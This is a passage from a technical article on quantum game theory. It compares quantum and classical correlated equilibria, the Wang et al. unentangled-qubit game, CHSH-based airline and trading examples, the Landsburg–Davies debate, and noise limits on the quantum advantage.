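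Conversely, qubits can serve as envelopes. With two players, two types each and one-bit messages, the source prepares four qubits, one for each type of each player. The device lets each player measure only one of their two qubits, and only to see whether it is |0⟩ or |1⟩. The source can prepare the qubits in a state that gives the four results the same joint probabilities as the messages in the paper envelopes.

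To go beyond sealed envelopes, at least one player must therefore have incompatible measurements. Milchtaich finds it somewhat unintuitive that the incompatibility is among one player's own measurements. Alice's measurements are always compatible with Bob's. Incompatibility is essential in the game where the types are never both 1, but not in the game that pays 4 and 15.

Milchtaich's result refines La Mura's remark that an advantage requires measurements that do not commute. The remark holds for players who can make all their compatible measurements together and so read the whole list. If the device allows only one measurement, compatible measurements can also sustain outcomes that an open list cannot. The secrecy then depends on the device, because quantum theory allows a player with full access to measure both qubits.

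### Seven nested kinds of equilibrium

Milchtaich's ordering includes all of the five basic classes except Nash equilibrium. It adds a class wider than all of these, in which an adviser knows the types without asking, and two classes between quantum and classical correlated equilibrium. Each class in the table contains all those below it.

| Class | How advice reaches the players | Example that is not in the next class |
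|---|---|---|
| Informed adviser | An adviser who knows both types sends messages | The two coins, when nothing is at stake if both types are 1 |
| Communication | Players report their types to a mediator | Each player plays the other's type, in a game where every payoff is 0 |
| Belief-invariant communication | The same, but no message reveals anything about the other player's type | A PR box in the CHSH game |
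| Quantum | Players choose among the measurements on a supplied device | The entangled strategy for the CHSH game |
| Quantum and addressed letters | Either method can sustain the behaviour | The game in which the types are never both 1 |
| Sealed envelopes | Players choose which envelope to open | The two coins, with payoffs of 2 and 3 |
| Classical correlated | Players see an open list | |

Addressed letters have no row of their own because they sustain some equilibria that are not quantum equilibria and fail to sustain some that are. The entangled strategy for the CHSH game violates a Bell inequality, so letters cannot reproduce it. In the game where a player of type 1 wants to open the wrong envelope, letters can sustain the two-coin behaviour but particles cannot, because that player would also want to make the wrong measurement.

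In this scheme, every quantum equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium, because a mediator who asks for the players' types can replace the particles. Lying to the mediator has the same effect as making the measurement for another type, and no player in a quantum equilibrium gains by doing that.

All seven classes remain distinct even in very small games. The examples in the table have two players with two types and two actions each, a common payoff, and rules that stay the same if Alice and Bob swap places. The target behaviours have the same symmetry. So the classes differ even when the players have no conflicting interests and their positions are symmetric.

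### From behaviours to payoffs

The ordering compares behaviours, but economists often care only about expected payoffs, and different behaviours can give the same payoffs. In the first row of the table, for example, the two coins give each player an average of 0.25, and no mediator can sustain that behaviour by asking for types. But an open list can also give each player 0.25. The adviser sends each player a random bit, with a correlation of 1/3 between the two bits, and each player plays the bit they receive. Their average payoff is 1/3 for three of the four pairs of types and 0 for the fourth, so it is 0.25 overall.

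If this always happened, the seven classes would give the same payoffs and the distinctions between them would matter little. Milchtaich proves that the classes remain distinct when we compare the full list of players' expected payoffs. His proof adds *dummy players*, who have one type, one action and no influence on anyone. There is one dummy for each combination of the original players' types and actions, so a game the size of CHSH needs sixteen. Each dummy gets 1 if its combination occurs and 0 otherwise.

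A dummy's expected payoff is therefore the probability that its combination of types and actions occurs. In the game that pays 4 and 15, for instance, the dummy for types (0, 0) and actions (0, 1) expects 1/4 × 25/68, or 0.092. The sixteen payoffs together determine the entire behaviour, so different behaviours always give different sets of payoffs. The dummies do not affect Alice's and Bob's incentives, so any advice that works in the original game also works in the larger one. Therefore, if no open list can reproduce a quantum equilibrium in the original game, no open list can reproduce its payoffs in the larger game.

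Milchtaich builds the dummies' payoffs for the proof, much as other authors build payoffs to reward a Bell violation, although the dummies can be thought of as outsiders who care about what Alice and Bob do but have no say in it. The proof also concerns the whole list of payoffs, not their total. Exactly one dummy wins in each round, so the dummies always add 1 to the total. With entangled particles, the eighteen players in the enlarged game expect a total of 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, compared with 7.5 + 7.5 + 1 = 16 if Alice and Bob both always play 0.

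## A version that needs no entanglement

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues published a game in which keeping a secret raises the players' average payoff, and a single unentangled qubit is enough to keep it. In Milchtaich's games, entangled particles stop a player from learning too much, but the players could earn more by ignoring the particles. In the games with conflicting interests, entangled players do earn more, but only by violating a Bell inequality.

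### The rules

Alice has no type in this game. She chooses x herself, along with her action a. Bob still receives a random bit y and chooses b, but he must also guess Alice's x. Let V be 1 if they meet the CHSH condition, a XOR b = x AND y, and 0 if they don't. Let W be +4 if Bob guesses x correctly and −4 if he doesn't. The payoffs are

Alice: V − 2ΛW, and Bob: V + ΛW.

The number Λ sets the stakes of this side bet. At Λ = 1/8, if Bob guesses right, he gains 1/2 and Alice loses 1, which is the most she can get from winning the CHSH part. If he guesses wrong, he loses 1/2 and Alice gains 1. Social welfare here is the average of the two payoffs, V − ΛW/2. Alice's stake is twice Bob's, so welfare falls if he guesses right more often than wrong.

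Without the bet, Alice could always choose x = 0 and a = 0, Bob could always play 0, and they would win every round. The CHSH part is difficult only if Bob cannot predict x.

### Why Alice wants to hide her choice

Suppose Alice chooses x = 0 with probability 0.6. Bob's best response is to always guess 0, which makes W average 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8. A message containing information about x gives Bob a similar advantage. If Bob guessed 0 more often than 1, Alice could profit by choosing 1. On its own, the bet therefore has only one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins and W averages zero.

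Classical advice gives Bob a list of two answers, b0 and b1, one for each of his types. The list wins for both types only if b0 = a and b1 = a XOR x. But then b0 XOR b1 = x, so Bob can work out Alice's choice by comparing his two answers. The source therefore has to give him worse answers or let him win the bet.

Giving Bob two sealed envelopes, one with the answer for each of his types, would solve the problem if someone could stop him from opening both. He would open only the envelope for his type, so the players would win every round, and x would stay secret because each answer on its own is a fair coin toss independent of x. Wang and colleagues' scheme instead packs both answers into one qubit, which causes some errors.

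### Two bits for Alice and one qubit for Bob

The source picks x and a with two fair coin tosses and tells Alice the results. It then prepares a qubit for Bob:

| x | a | Winning answer if y = 0 | Winning answer if y = 1 | Direction of Bob's qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 45° |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 135° |

Bob measures at 22.5 degrees if y = 0 and at −22.5 degrees if y = 1, as in the ordinary CHSH strategy, and plays the result. He guesses x by tossing a coin. In every row and for both of Bob's types, the qubit's arrow lies 22.5 degrees from the direction of the winning answer, so the players win with probability 0.854.

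If Alice and Bob shared an entangled pair and Alice measured her half at 0 or 45 degrees, Bob's qubit would end up in one of these four states. But the source can prepare the states directly. The players' joint state is *separable*, meaning that a source can make it by drawing from a list at random and preparing each player's part separately. Alice needs no quantum equipment. Bob's four states are also the signals used in BB84, the quantum cryptography protocol that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984.

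### Checking that it is an equilibrium

Bob cannot learn x from his qubit. For either value of x, the qubit's two possible directions are equally likely and at right angles, so any measurement gives 0 half the time, as it would on half of an entangled pair. His side of the bet therefore averages zero whatever he guesses. He also can't win the CHSH part more often than he could with an entangled pair, because a better measurement on these four states would also work on his half of the pair and let the players exceed Tsirelson's bound.

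Alice cannot gain from the bet, because Bob's guess is a coin toss. But she knows which state he holds, and might use that to win more often. Suppose the source tells her x = 0 and a = 0. These are her chances of winning:

| Alice plays (x, a) | If y = 0 | If y = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, as advised | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 0, 1 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 1, 0 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 0.5 |
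| 1, 1 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.5 |

The other three messages lead to the same averages, so she always does best to obey. Each player's expected payoff is 0.854 for every value of Λ.

The secret is safe only if Bob receives a single qubit. If the source mistakenly sent him two photons in the same state, he could measure them jointly and guess x correctly three times in four.

### The best that classical advice can do

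Wang and colleagues used linear programming to search for the best classical correlated equilibrium. They report that its welfare falls to 3/4, the classical limit of the CHSH game, once Λ reaches 1/8. For smaller Λ, they describe a plan in which Alice always chooses x = 0 and a = 0, and Bob always plays 0 and guesses 0. The players win every round, Alice gets 1 − 8Λ and Bob gets 1 + 4Λ, so welfare is 1 − 2Λ. This exceeds 0.854 when Λ is below about 0.073.

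They say the plan is valid up to Λ = 1/8, where Alice's payoff reaches zero, but she would abandon it at a much smaller Λ. If she switches to x = 1, she wins only half the rounds, but Bob's guess is always wrong, so her payoff is 1/2 + 8Λ. This is more than the 1 − 8Λ she gets from the plan once Λ exceeds 1/32, or about 0.031.

To find the best classical equilibrium above that point, let v be the players' chance of winning and let w be Bob's edge, meaning his chance of a right guess minus his chance of a wrong one. Welfare is then v − 2Λw. Two conditions limit it:

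- Bob's list of answers can suit only one value of x. It wins every time against that value and half the time against the other. If he thinks one value has probability p, his edge is 2p − 1 and the players win with probability at most p + (1 − p)/2. So v is at most 3/4 + w/4.
- Alice can switch to the other value of x and toss a coin for a. She then wins half the time and turns Bob's edge against him, which gives her 1/2 + 8Λw. She obeys only if v − 8Λw is at least as large.

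For Λ between 1/32 and 1/8, welfare is highest when both conditions hold with equality. Then w = 1/(64Λ − 1), and the best classical welfare is

3/4 + (1/4 − 2Λ)/(64Λ − 1).

The source can do this by choosing a list for Bob at random. It usually gives Alice the x and a that go with that list, but sometimes gives her the other x and an a chosen at random.

| Λ | The simple plan, if Alice obeyed | Best classical equilibrium | One qubit |
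|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.854 |
| 0.031 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.854 |
| 0.041 | 0.918 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.854 |
| 0.073 | 0.854 | 0.778 | 0.854 |
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.854 |
| 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.854 |

The quantum advantage therefore begins at Λ of about 0.041, well below the 0.073 calculated from the simple plan. In the formula, each unit of Bob's edge adds at most 1/4 to the chance of winning and reduces welfare by 2Λ. Leaking information about x stops being worthwhile when 2Λ reaches 1/4, which confirms the cutoff at Λ = 1/8.

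For larger stakes, both players prefer the qubit to every classical equilibrium, which meets the standard Rai and Paul set for their own game. Alice can get at most 0.75 from classical advice when Λ is at least 1/32. Bob can get more because he profits from leaks, but his best classical payoff drops below 0.854 when Λ passes about 0.135.

### Games that quantum players always win

The same construction works for other games. *Quantum Pseudo-Telepathy* defines a pseudo-telepathy game as one that players with enough entanglement are certain to win and classical players are not. For any two-player game of this kind in which the types are independent, Wang and colleagues let Alice choose her own type and add a bet on it. They prove three things:

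1. For every Λ above zero, a separable state gives a quantum correlated equilibrium with welfare 1.
2. No classical correlated equilibrium produces the same behaviour.
3. As Λ grows, the best classical welfare comes as close as one likes to the classical limit of the original game, or falls below it.

The first part holds because the bet averages zero whatever one player does, as long as the other follows the advice, and nobody can improve on winning every round. This argument does not cover the CHSH game, because quantum players lose 15 per cent of rounds. After seeing her x and a, Alice might find that a different pair wins more often, so Wang and colleagues had to check her four options separately.

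For the second part, suppose an open list reproduced the behaviour. If Bob could learn nothing about x from the list, classical players could use it as a shared random number in the original game and win every round, which is impossible. So Bob must learn something about x from some lists. He would then use this to improve his guess, and the arrangement would not be an equilibrium.

The main example is the magic square game. Alice chooses which row to fill in, and Bob is given a column and guesses her row. W is 18 for a right guess and −9 for a wrong one, so a random guess again averages zero. The source sends Alice her row and its entries, and sends Bob two qubits. For one of the three rows, Bob's qubits are entangled with each other, but they are never entangled with anything Alice holds. The players win every round, compared with a classical limit of 8/9 for the original game.

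Wang and colleagues noticed that in their calculations the best classical welfare reaches the classical limit at a finite Λ, rather than only approaching it, and they ask whether this always happens. For two players, the estimates in their proof imply that it does. Let the size of a leak, ε, be how far Bob's advice moves his beliefs about x on average. A leak of size ε raises the chance of winning by at most ε, but it raises the average of W by at least kε, where k is a fixed number for each game. The increase in W lowers welfare by at least Λkε/2, so no leak improves welfare once Λ is at least 2/k. For the magic square k is 13.5, so the best classical welfare reaches the classical limit at or before Λ = 0.148.

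Wang and colleagues also extend the theorem to more players, using the GHZ game as the example. This game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, is the three-player game of Abbott and colleagues with its types and actions relabelled. If the bits x, y and z are all 0, the answers a, b and c must contain an even number of 1s. If exactly two of the bits are 1, the answers must contain an odd number of 1s. In the other four cases, they let the players win automatically, which makes the types independent and raises the classical limit from 3/4 to 7/8. In the altered version, Alice and Bob choose x and y, and the third player, Charlie, receives z and guesses x and y. According to the theorem, the best classical welfare approaches a value no greater than 7/8 as Λ grows.

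That extension fails for the GHZ game. Suppose a classical source draws x, y and a at random, sets b = a XOR (x OR y), and sends x and a to Alice and y and b to Bob. Charlie always plays 0 and guesses at random. The players then win every round, and Charlie knows nothing about x or y, so the bet averages zero. Nobody can gain by deviating, so classical advice gives welfare of 1 for every Λ. The original game is hard because Bob has to choose b without knowing x. In the altered version the source chooses x, so it can set b using x, and the bet penalises leaks to Charlie but not leaks between Alice and Bob. Wang and colleagues omit the proof for this case and argue that one can treat Alice and Bob as a single player, but a single player would not need entanglement to win. This problem does not affect the two-player results.

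### Earlier claims of an advantage without entanglement

Lowe (2023), in *Quantum advantage beyond entanglement in Bayesian game theory*, claimed a quantum advantage in Bayesian games beyond entangled states, three years before Wang and colleagues described theirs as the first. Lowe attributed the advantage to *quantum discord*, the part of the information shared by two systems that no measurement on one of them can extract. Unentangled states can have discord. In the altered CHSH game, for example, Bob's qubit and Alice's two bits share one bit of information, but he can extract at most half a bit by measuring.

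Lowe's game is the CHSH game with payoffs of 1 and −1 and the winning condition reversed, so that the players win by matching when both types are 1 and by differing otherwise. The source prepares both qubits at 0 degrees or both at an angle that Lowe varies. The players may measure only at angles between 0 and 45 degrees (in the convention used here) and must play what they measure. If both qubits always point at 0 degrees, the best average payoff under these rules is 0.25. If both qubits point at 0 degrees half the time and at 78.75 degrees otherwise, the best average payoff rises to 0.302.

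These payoffs correspond to winning 62.5 and 65.1 per cent of rounds. Players without particles can win 75 per cent, a payoff of 0.5, if Alice always plays 0 and Bob always plays 1. In the journal version, Lowe (2024) acknowledges that separable states can never exceed the unrestricted classical payoff in this game, and lists the restriction on measurements as a significant limitation. The strategy is also not an equilibrium if players may ignore their particles, because Bob can raise the average payoff from 0.302 to 0.333 by always playing 1 when his type is 0.

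Lowe's claim came first, but it compares two states under rules that stop the players from using their best classical strategy. Wang and colleagues let both players make any measurement and ignore any result, and their qubit still does better than any classical advice. They agree with Lowe that discord is necessary for an advantage, but think it far-fetched that discord alone is enough. *Linking quantum discord with Bayesian game theory* (2024) describes the relation between discord and Nash equilibria in adversarial Bayesian games as not yet understood.

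Two other papers claim advantages without entanglement. *Quantum Locality in Game Strategy* (2017) reports that separable states can beat classical strategies in a non-zero-sum game. Wei and Zhang (2015), in *Quantum game players can have advantage without discord*, present a zero-sum game with a fair classical equilibrium in which the first player to use a quantum computer gains a large advantage over a classical opponent. As Lowe points out, the players in these papers use quantum operations as their strategies, so the results belong with the quantised games rather than games in which particles only provide advice.

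Milchtaich came closer with qubits that serve as sealed envelopes. They need no entanglement, since a source could prepare each one as |0⟩ or |1⟩, but they rely on a device to keep their contents secret. In the altered CHSH game, however, Bob learns nothing about x, whatever he does with his qubit.

### Is the game a disguised Bell test?

Wang and colleagues concede that "cheating might be suspected", because each of their examples starts from a nonlocal game. They reply that they changed the types, actions and payoffs enough for a very different state to serve as advice. The suspicion is understandable, since V is the CHSH payoff, the two welfare figures are 0.75 and 0.854, the same as in the CHSH game, and Bob's states are those that a measurement on an entangled pair would produce.

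However, the players cannot violate a Bell inequality, because only Bob has a type. A source with ordinary random numbers could reproduce this behaviour by drawing x and a, then an answer for each of Bob's types. These draws fail as advice only because Bob would see both answers. The size of the stakes matters for the same reason. At Λ = 0 classical players win every round and using the qubit makes them do worse, whereas a Bell test limits classical players whatever the incentives.

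The advantage also survives without the doubled stake, which is designed to penalize leaks. If Alice and Bob bet equal amounts, with payoffs V − ΛW and V + ΛW, welfare is the chance of winning. The same two conditions then limit classical players to 3/4 + 1/(4(32Λ − 1)) once Λ is at least 1/16, and the qubit beats this limit when Λ exceeds about 0.107. The doubled stake does explain the sharp cutoff, since with equal stakes the classical limit approaches 3/4 as Λ grows but never reaches it.

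Milchtaich's objection to tailor-made payoffs is harder to answer. The bet exists only to make Alice keep a secret, and both players would be better off if they could cancel it. Sealed envelopes, or a mediator who asks Bob for his type, would also be better advice than the qubit, because they would let the players win every round. But the qubit needs neither an enforcer nor a report from Bob. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone can find a real-world game, not designed for the purpose, in which separable or other quantum states give a tangible advantage.

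## Firms and traders as the players

A business problem with the structure of the CHSH game needs two decision-makers who each receive a private piece of news, choose between two options, and cannot talk after they hear the news. They must also want different actions for one combination of news and the same action for the other three. Economists and physicists have proposed several such problems, with airlines, traders or investors in the roles of Alice and Bob.

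### Two airlines with private forecasts

*Quantum Strategies*, by the economists Dahl and Landsburg (2011), gives the most detailed example. Two airlines each have a plane with 98 seats. Ninety-eight travellers will pay up to 1 for a ticket, and on some days another 38 will pay up to 5.68. Each airline privately receives an independent forecast, which is good or bad with equal probability. The 38 extra travellers turn up unless both forecasts are bad. (One sentence in the paper reverses the forecasts, but the payoffs fit only this version.) Each airline then announces a low price of 1 or a high price of 5.68. A flight costs 48 to run.

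Let type 0 be a good forecast and type 1 a bad one, and let action 0 be the low price and action 1 the high one. The profits are these:

| Prices | Both forecasts bad (types 1,1) | At least one good |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | 1, 1 | 20, 20 |
| low, high | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |
| high, low | 0, 50 | 0, 50 |
| high, high | 0, 0 | 60, 60 |

If both forecasts are bad, one plane can carry everyone. An airline that flies alone makes 98 − 48 = 50, while two that share the travellers make 1 each, so the airlines' total profit is highest when their prices differ. With at least one good forecast, it is highest when both charge the high price. This fits the CHSH rule only loosely, because the rule also accepts two low prices, which give a total of 40, less than the 50 from different prices. Matching prices give a higher total on average only if enough of the matches are at the high price.

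Dahl and Landsburg report that without particles the only equilibrium is that both airlines always charge the low price, which gives each an average profit of 15.25. They add that shared random advice does not help. The table of one airline's average profits shows why.

| | Rival: always low | Rival: high on good news | Rival: high on bad news | Rival: always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always low** | 15.25 | 30.25 | 35 | 50 |
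| **High on good news** | 5.25 | 27.75 | 32.5 | 55 |
| **High on bad news** | 10 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 40 |
| **Always high** | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

"Always high" pays less than "always low" in every column, so no advice can persuade an airline to choose "always high". Once we delete its row and column, "high on good news" pays less than "always low" in every remaining column. After we delete that strategy too, the same is true of "high on bad news", which leaves only "always low".

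In the quantum strategy, the airlines share the usual entangled pair, and each charges the low price for a result of 0 and the high price for a 1. The first airline measures at 25.3 degrees after a good forecast and at −25.3 after a bad one. The second measures at 0 degrees after a good forecast and at 50.6 after a bad one. These four directions are evenly spaced, as in the CHSH strategy, but slightly farther apart. Prices differ 94 per cent of the time when both forecasts are bad and match 82 per cent of the time otherwise. Each airline earns 33.83 on average, more than twice the classical figure.

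The airlines are rivals, so we have to check that they would follow this strategy. As long as both measure their particles, high and low matches are equally likely and the two airlines have the same expected profit. A better measurement for one would then be better for both, and Dahl and Landsburg chose the angles that maximise this common profit. An airline could also ignore its particle:

| Forecast | Charge low | Charge high | Follow the particle |
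|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 30.25 | 15 | 30.40 |
| good | 35 | 30 | 37.26 |

Following the particle's measurement result is best in both rows, but only by a small margin in the first. If coin tosses replaced the measurement results in more than about 2 per cent of rounds, an airline with a bad forecast would do better to always charge the low price.

### What the airlines gain from secrecy

The entangled strategy violates the CHSH inequality, with S of about 2.79, but the rise in profit does not depend on a violation. If the airlines could commit to always charging the high price, they would earn 45 each without any entangled particles. They cannot, because an airline with a bad forecast would undercut the other.

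Classical advice can also beat the entangled pair if each airline sees only part of it. An adviser could give each airline two sealed envelopes, one to open after a good forecast and one after a bad forecast. In eight rounds out of nine, the adviser picks an airline by tossing a coin and writes "high" in both of its envelopes. The other airline's envelopes read "high" for a good forecast and "low" for a bad one. In the remaining round, all four envelopes read "low". An airline that can open only one envelope has nothing to gain by disobeying it or by opening the wrong one, and each airline earns 39.5 on average. But an airline with a good forecast that opened both envelopes and found "high" twice would charge low, so someone would have to prevent airlines from opening both, as in Milchtaich's games.

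Travellers would be worse off if the airlines used the entangled strategy. Dahl and Landsburg compare the airlines' combined profit with what travellers save by paying less than they were willing to pay.

| | No particles | Entangled pair | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers' savings | 133.5 | 78.9 | 0 |
| Airlines' profit | 30.5 | 67.7 | 102.5 |
| Total | 164 | 146.6 | 102.5 |

They conclude that a regulator would want to ban the particles but presumably could not, because nobody can tell from a price whether the airline looked at an entangled particle or an ordinary coin. This is true of one day's prices, but a regulator who obtained both airlines' forecasts for many days could calculate S, and a value reliably above 2 would be evidence of either entanglement or communication. The airlines would also have to obtain paired particles and agree on measurement directions beforehand,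 which could leave further evidence.

The example has private news and two options, but here competition law stops the airlines from talking. Dahl and Landsburg say that the analysis depends heavily on the numbers and that they chose these to focus on a particularly interesting case. The example proves that a pricing game of this kind can exist, but its profits are not taken from any real route.

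### Two traders too far apart to talk

*Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) gives an example in which distance keeps the players from communicating. Stock exchanges in New York and Shanghai accept new trades in much less time than light takes to travel between the two cities. Ann and Bob trade for the same team from distant places, and each can use either market. At any moment, each has to sell one of three assets (X, Y or Z), with equal probability, in exchange for the other two.

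If both have to sell the same asset, they compete, so they should use different markets. They get 0 if they do and −M if they don't. If they have to sell different assets, each buys what the other is selling, so they should use the same market. They get m, which is less than M, if they do and 0 if they don't. This is La Mura's three-type game with m in place of 9 and −M in place of −900. The traders therefore average at most 4m/9 without particles and m/2 with an entangled pair.

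This game is not the CHSH game, and would not be even with only two assets. The traders should then use different markets in two of the four cases, and they would succeed every time if Ann took X to market 1 and Y to market 2 while Bob did the reverse. Entanglement can help in a game with two types and two actions only if the players should act differently in an odd number of cases, or if the payoffs depend on more than whether the actions match.

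The communication delay between the markets is a real constraint, and traders on one team have no reason to disobey good advice. However, Brandenburger and La Mura assume the payoffs. They do not estimate m or M from trading data, or show that firms face this choice between markets. The reason for meeting is also doubtful. If Ann buys what Bob sells, part of the trade may be between the two of them, and their team gains nothing from that part.

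### Which coordination games can gain

*On coordination games with quantum correlations* (Kargin, 2007) gives a condition that rules out a quantum advantage in many business problems without any calculation of quantum strategies. When players have a common payoff and independent types, and the payoff depends on only one player's type, entangled particles cannot raise the payoff above what shared random numbers can achieve. An earlier version, *Coordination Games With Quantum Information*, adds that the payoff must also depend on both players' actions for entanglement to help.

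To see why, suppose that the payoff depends on Alice's type but not Bob's, and that the players have a quantum strategy. Bob's action is independent of Alice's type, so a source can draw his action in advance, with the same probabilities as in the quantum strategy, and tell both players. Alice then draws her own action with the probabilities that the quantum strategy gives for her type and Bob's action. This reproduces the joint distribution of Alice's type and the two actions, which is all the payoff depends on, so the average payoff stays the same. The argument uses only no-signalling, so a PR box would not help either.

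Kargin did not know whether the types have to be independent. They don't have to be if each player has only two actions. In that case, whether matching or differing is better on average for each of Alice's types does not depend on Bob's type, so we can relabel that type's actions so that matching is never worse. Both players can then use the same random number between 0 and 1, each playing 1 if it is below the probability that their type plays 1 in the quantum strategy. Every type plays 1 as often as before, and every pair of types matches as often as those probabilities allow. The average payoff is therefore at least as high as with the quantum strategy.

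So a head office that knows the state of demand gains nothing by sharing entangled particles with a factory that has no relevant information. The airlines and the traders pass this part of the test, because both players' information affects the payoff. Passing does not guarantee a gain, as the two-asset trading game shows. Kargin's example of this is a game in which one pair of actions is best for every combination of types.

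Kargin's result also depends on the players having a common payoff, so it does not cover firms that would misuse what they learn from classical advice. In the game of Wang and colleagues, only Bob has a type, yet a qubit helps because Alice wants to hide her choice from him.

### A market in CHSH wins

*Pricing of graph-based quantum portfolios from first principles* (Spencer, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) turns the CHSH game into a financial product. Alice is an investor who plays repeated rounds. An exchange deals the types and plays Bob's part. Before play begins, Alice pays a price to another trader, Charlie, who then pays her 1 for every round she wins.

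Alice can always play classically, which wins 75 per cent of rounds. To use an entangled pair, she must also buy claims on the results. There are eight claims, one for each winning combination of types and actions, and she buys them in bundles of two, one bundle for each pair of types. The exchange checks whether she has a bundle for the types it has just dealt. If she does, she and the exchange measure an entangled pair, which uses up the bundle. Otherwise, they play the classical strategy.

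The price depends on the quality of the exchange's particles. Both traders know that some fraction of the particle pairs is pure noise, for which measuring gives a win half the time, and they can buy sample pairs to estimate that fraction. In the worked example of 800 rounds, Alice buys 200 bundles for each pair of types. The pairs of types do not come up exactly 200 times each, so she expects to have the right bundle in about 780 rounds.

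| | Alice | Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of noise | 10% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of winning a quantum round | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Expected wins in 800 rounds | 653.23 | 639.43 |

Alice will pay up to 653.23 and Charlie will accept anything above 639.43, so they can trade at a price in between. Of that price, 600 is for the wins she could expect from classical play, and the rest, between 39.43 and 53.23, is for access to entanglement. Spencer and colleagues suggest the midpoint of that range, 46.33, or about 0.058 per bundle.

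The calculation shows how to price a bet on CHSH rounds, but Alice's wins are worth money only because the contract requires Charlie to pay for them, with no underlying business that makes them valuable. The trade is zero-sum, and if the two traders agreed about the noise, neither would expect to profit. Alice is also the only strategic player, since the exchange measures in fixed directions and has no stake in the result.

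The separation between the players is also a rule of the contract. The exchange assigns both types and receives Alice's answer, so it could choose Bob's answer with an ordinary random number generator and produce the same odds. Its check for bundles may also reveal Bob's type to Alice. Suppose she has run out of bundles for types (1,1) but still has some for (1,0). If her type is 1 and the exchange orders classical play, she can infer that Bob's type is also 1. He plays 0 in the usual classical strategy, so she could win for certain by playing 1. To prevent this, the exchange would have to hide her remaining stock from her or dictate her answers.

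Spencer and colleagues call such markets hypothetical. They study them because, as earlier work suggested, people may develop quantum financial assets if quantum computers become common. They do not claim to describe a need that investors have today.

### Is sharing particles cheating?

The argument over whether games with quantum advantage belong in economics began in October 2004, when Landsburg described the CHSH game in a guest post on Marginal Revolution. A referee asks each of two players "Do you like cats?" or "Do you like dogs?", choosing by coin toss. The players win if their answers differ, unless both are asked about dogs, in which case they win if their answers match. This is the CHSH game with one player's answers reversed. Landsburg concluded that game theory "changes dramatically" when players have quantum technology.

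Daniel Davies (2004) replied in *Econophysicobabble*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that he could do better with a pencil, by writing down his question and answer, walking to Landsburg's office and showing him the note. In his view, a game either allows communication or it doesn't, and economists do not care whether the players use carrier pigeons or particles. Some readers made the same point with mobile phones as the example.

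Landsburg answered that no information passes between the players. If both players had to reply before light could travel from one room to the other, a phone would be useless, but the particles would still raise the players' winning rate. Davies at first claimed that he could use the particles to send the words "Mary Had A Little Lamb", which the no-signalling result rules out.

His second post, *Raining cats and dogs …* (Daniel, 2004), made a subtler case. Davies imagined playing with his fellow blogger John Quiggin, who answers by tossing a coin. Quiggin's butler, Lurch, notes the question and the answer, walks over to Davies and tells him what to say. With the right instructions they win every round (Davies first put it at seven in eight, and a reader corrected him). Davies never learns which question Quiggin heard. He argued that this would be a game without communication by Landsburg's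 standard, even though sending a butler is plainly cheating.

The comparison is flawed because Quiggin could send Davies a message through Lurch but not through a particle, whose result he cannot choose. When Davies hears the question about cats, he has to differ from Quiggin, so Lurch's instruction is always the opposite of Quiggin's answer. Quiggin could therefore stop tossing coins and choose his answers to spell out a message. Davies also argued that he would know from his mounting losses if Quiggin turned against him and made the wrong measurements. But Davies would learn about the losses from the referee, not from his particle.

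Letting the butler choose both players' answers repairs the example. He is then the adviser from the section on the 75 per cent limit, who gives each player a random bit that reveals nothing about the other's type. Dahl and Landsburg accept that a mediator who sees both questions could imitate the particles. They reply that they want to model what quantum technology can do, and that such a mediator could also win every round, which particles cannot. The butler also has to learn both questions, whereas a source of particles works without receiving either.

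Davies could also appeal to a stricter rule, that players in a game without communication must act on independent information. Players who share entangled particles break this rule, but so do players who watch the same coin toss. The rule would also exclude Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on related signals from outside the game. A referee who allows shared coins therefore needs another reason to forbid entangled particles. Landsburg's *Quantum Game Theory* (2011) describes all equilibria with quantum randomisation as correlated equilibria in Aumann's sense. But Aumann's use of shared signals does not by itself justify allowing the particles, because a player's type determines which measurement to make but does not change a classical signal. For games with private types, Landsburg's description is true only if the adviser who sends the signals may know the types,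 as in Milchtaich's wide use of the term. The airlines' quantum equilibrium is not a correlated equilibrium in the narrower sense.

In *Cats, Dogs and Quantum Mechanics* (2011), a post on his blog The Big Questions, Landsburg argued that a referee can detect and forbid a phone call but cannot tell entangled particles from ordinary ones. A reader objected that anyone watching would see the players take out their equipment after each question. Each is right about a different setting. A referee who searches the players can enforce a ban on entangled particles by confiscating everything they carry. The players would still remember a fixed plan, so the ban would bring their winning rate back to 75 per cent. Landsburg's argument applies to firms, because nobody searches their offices before they set a price.

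One of Landsburg's attempts to explain the effect may have added to the confusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Quantum Game Theory, Revisited* (2004), two people receive coloured tennis balls. The balls always have opposite colours unless both people wear sunglasses, in which case they always match. Landsburg noted that real correlations are weaker. The story describes a PR box, but Quiggin took it for an account of ordinary polarised light.

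Davies had better reason to doubt that the result mattered to economists. When a reader asked Landsburg for even one remotely plausible situation in which entanglement would matter in practice, he replied, "Short answer: no." He later added that nobody would ever play the cats and dogs game, with or without particles, and defended it as an exercise that might give some insight into more complicated situations. The same reader asked how two parties could have a quantum link but no ordinary one. One answer, from the airline example, is that the law may forbid them to talk, although firms can break the law. Another, from the trading example, is that they may not have time to talk, since no message can travel faster than light.

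## Noise, lost particles and timing in real play

Traders who wanted to coordinate with entangled particles would need a good pair ready for each decision and equipment that could measure it before the deadline. The 85.4 per cent winning probability assumes perfect pairs and detectors. With real equipment, the advantage shrinks and can disappear.

### How much noise the players can afford

Suppose noise shrinks all four correlations by the same factor v, which physicists call the *visibility*. Then S = 2√2 × v, and

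winning probability = 1/2 + v/(2√2).

This exceeds 75 per cent only if v is above 1/√2, or about 0.707.

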